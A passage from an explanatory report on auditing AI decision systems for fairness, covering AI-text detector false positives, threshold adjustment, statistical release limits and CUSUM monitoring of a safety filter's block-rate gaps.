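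The label is less certain for newer text. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran a 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and some from general forums. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of those from the general forums. Some posts dated from as late as 2024, so a few may have been AI-generated. If an extra 0.4% of posts in the autism forums were AI-generated, and the detector caught them, correct detections would explain the whole gap. Chambers and Kelley acknowledge that unequal use of AI would undermine their comparison.

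People also disagree about what the label "AI-written" should cover. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the commercial detector Pangram flagged 64–80% of human abstracts that AI had lightly edited, and its competitor GPTZero flagged 38–49%. These flags are false positives only if light editing doesn't count as AI writing. English learners may use AI more often to translate or polish their work. If so, the additional flags they receive would reflect a higher base rate of AI writing if the label covers those uses, and a higher false positive rate if it doesn't.

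A detector's error rate can also be much higher per person than per document. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) confirmed that GPTZero and Pangram seldom flagged pre-ChatGPT essays as AI-written, but the false-positive rate was higher per applicant because each applicant submits several essays. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of essays and its errors are independent, about 5% of honest applicants with five essays will have at least one flagged.

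An AI system can come close to demographic parity and still decide some individual cases almost arbitrarily. For *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite 1,000 consumer complaints in styles associated with different ages, education levels and social classes, keeping the facts the same. Three AI systems then decided whether each complainant should receive money. The average gaps between groups were at most 0.5 points, but two versions of the same complaint received different decisions 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. In the one system that Priest analyzed in detail, most of this variation had causes other than the intended social cues, such as incidental wording and the order of the options.

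Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in a standard style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its social-class gap by 87%, but reversed two of the gaps in another system. The rewriting didn't make individual decisions more consistent in either system.

The next table shows what we can conclude about the criteria from each audit. Demographic parity was so expensive in lending mainly because base rates really differed between groups, and none of the audits established such a difference.

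| Audit | What it compared | Source of labels | Base-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues; Vohra and Ravikiran; Roy and colleagues; Tripathy and Buckmann | Decisions on the same application under different names | None needed | Zero by design |
| Bowen and colleagues | Decisions on the same application with different stated races | None needed; late payments on approved loans as a check | Zero by design; unknown among real applicants |
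| Anzenberg and colleagues | Selection rates | Employers' decisions, used for accuracy | Unknown |
| Azime and colleagues | Selection rates and true positive rates | Recorded loan outcomes | Assumed to match the records |
| Park and colleagues | Flags on original and edited documents | Date of writing | Zero for the older documents |
| Chambers and Kelley | Flags on two sets of posts | None; all posts assumed to be human | Assumed to be zero |
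| Priest | Remedies for the same complaint in different styles | None needed | Assumed to be zero, if rewriting kept the facts |

### Adjusting thresholds in eight evaluations

Once an audit finds a gap, the easiest way to correct a finished model is to set a different threshold for each group. The September 2026 study mentioned earlier, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested this on 21 combinations of model and dataset, from fields including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. It measured the gap in selection rates between the most and least selected groups. Adjusting the thresholds narrowed 9 of the 14 gaps above 20 percentage points and widened 3 of the 4 gaps below 5 points.

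The second result is weaker than it sounds because all four cases come from two lending datasets, and the three gaps that grew widened only from 1.8 to 1.9 points, from 0.5 to 1.6 and from 0.9 to 3.1. The first count also includes one law-school dataset twice. Counting it once leaves 6 successes out of 11 or 7 out of 12, depending on which version one drops.

Most of the failures among the large gaps came from measuring very small groups. The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and these groups determined the reported gap. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people raised the number of successes from 9 to 13 out of 14.

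The remaining failure was a random forest that predicted students' results. Random forests can fit their training data almost perfectly, and thresholds chosen on that data widened the model's gap from 23.5 points to 36.3. Thresholds chosen on held-out data reduced the gap to 0.7 points. Using held-out data produced smaller improvements for the other types of model, and it is not always better.

An adjustment can close the gap between groups and still do more harm than good. On data from Lending Club, an online lender, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Adjustment brought the ratio to 0.97, but the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%, though only 20% of borrowers defaulted. A lender using these predictions would have closed the gap by refusing far more people,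 both rich and poor. The constraint may not explain the whole increase, because the adjustment also changed the accuracy measure used to choose the thresholds.

### Releasing a model below a limit

A company might release a model only if the measured gap between groups is below a limit, such as 5 percentage points. Suppose it tests equal opportunity on 500 qualified people from each group, and the true positive rates are about 80%. The standard error of the gap is then about 2.5 points. A model with no real gap would pass about 95% of the time, but a model with a real gap of 8 points would still pass about 12% of the time.

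To be more cautious, the company could require strong evidence that the real gap is below 5 points. One common rule requires the measured gap plus 1.645 standard errors to be less than 5 points. With 500 people per group, the measured gap would have to be under about 0.8 points, and even a perfectly fair model would pass only about a quarter of the time. With 2,000 per group, the same model would pass about 98% of the time. Enforcing the limit this strictly is therefore practical only with a lot of labeled data, which companies seldom have for small groups.

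Comparing the best-treated group with the worst-treated one makes chance errors larger. If a rule selects half of the people in each of six groups, and a company tests the rule on 25 people from each, the highest and lowest measured selection rates will differ by about 25 percentage points on average, even though the true rates are equal.

The amount of useful data for the safety filter depends on the fairness criterion. The next table assumes a random sample of 10,000 requests from each group.

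| Gap the company wants to measure | Usable requests in A and B | Labels needed? | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests blocked | 10,000 and 10,000 | No | 0.27 points |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,900 and 9,700 | Yes | 0.20 points |
| Harmful requests caught | 100 and 300 | Yes | 3.5 points |

There are enough harmless requests for the company to measure them precisely, but reviewers have to label the whole sample. They would find so few harmful requests that a gap of 5 percentage points in the share caught could easily be due to chance.

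The limit on the gap also has to suit the decision. Some researchers treat a selection gap below 10 percentage points as acceptable. Any filter that blocks less than 10% of each group's requests would meet that standard, however badly it treated one group. The safety filter's gap is only 1.8 points, even in the version where it wrongly blocks B's harmless requests almost twice as often as A's. For rare decisions, a limit on the ratio of the two block rates would be more informative.

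### After the release

A measured gap applies only to the model version tested. In the name-swap audit by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favored White-sounding names by 2.1 points, GPT-4o-mini favored Black-sounding names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. An employer would need a new test whenever its screening software switched models, even if the employer's instructions stayed the same.

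Demographic parity is much easier to monitor than equal opportunity because it needs no labels. Suppose an update makes the safety filter block 3% of harmless requests in B instead of 2%. The total block rate rises from 4.6% to 5.6%, which the company could detect with high confidence from its next 10,000 requests. It would need about 4,000 labeled harmless requests to detect the change with equal confidence from harmless requests alone.

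However, the selection gap also changes when the users change. If the share of harmful requests in B rose from 3% to 6%, the gap in block rates would grow from 1.8 points to 4.4 with no change to the filter. If the share fell to 1%, the gap would disappear. The equal opportunity gap would stay at zero in both cases. A change in the selection gap is therefore a good reason to label a fresh sample, but does not by itself show that the filter has become less fair.

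The eight-evaluation study simulated this kind of monitoring with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It treated selection gaps up to 10 points as acceptable and allowed 1 more point for noise. After each check, the monitor updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + gap − 11 points)

The monitor raises an alert when the total excess passes 10 points. A steady gap of 19 points triggers an alert at the second check, and a steady gap of 12 points triggers one at the eleventh. A small excess can therefore trigger an alert if it persists, while a single bad week may not.

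Nine of the 21 adjusted models triggered an alert within two checks because their gaps had never fallen below 10 points. One was an income model whose gap had shrunk from 29 points to 19, so it would have passed an audit that checked only whether the adjustment had helped. The simulation then moved every model's gap 60% of the way back towards its original size. Five more models triggered alerts seven or eight checks into this shift, and the other seven never did. The size of the shift was an assumption, so these results show how the monitor works, not how often real models drift.

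### The cases beside lending

The table applies the four conditions behind the costs in lending to the decisions above. Depending on the decision, "selected" means let through, invited, approved, cleared as human-written or paid.

| Decision | Do base rates differ? | How accurate are the predictions? | What does a wrong selection cost? | Can selection harm the person selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
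| Ordinary lending | Often | Moderately, and less so for some groups | Much of the loan | Yes, if they default |
| Loan decisions by a language model | Probably as in ordinary lending | Usually less accurate than a simple statistical model in the tests by Azime and colleagues | Much of the loan | Yes, if they default |
| Safety filter | Unknown if reviewers may misjudge a dialect | Depends on the filter and on the reviewers | From nothing to serious harm to other people | Seldom |
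| Hiring screen | Unknown, because labels record employers' choices | Moderately accurate at predicting employers; unknown for job performance | An interview, or a bad hire if nobody checks | Sometimes, if they leave another job and then fail |
| AI-text detector | Unknown for recent writing | From almost no false positives to nothing but false positives | An undetected use of AI | Seldom |
| Complaint decisions | Unknown | Unknown, because there is no agreed right answer | One unjustified payment | No |
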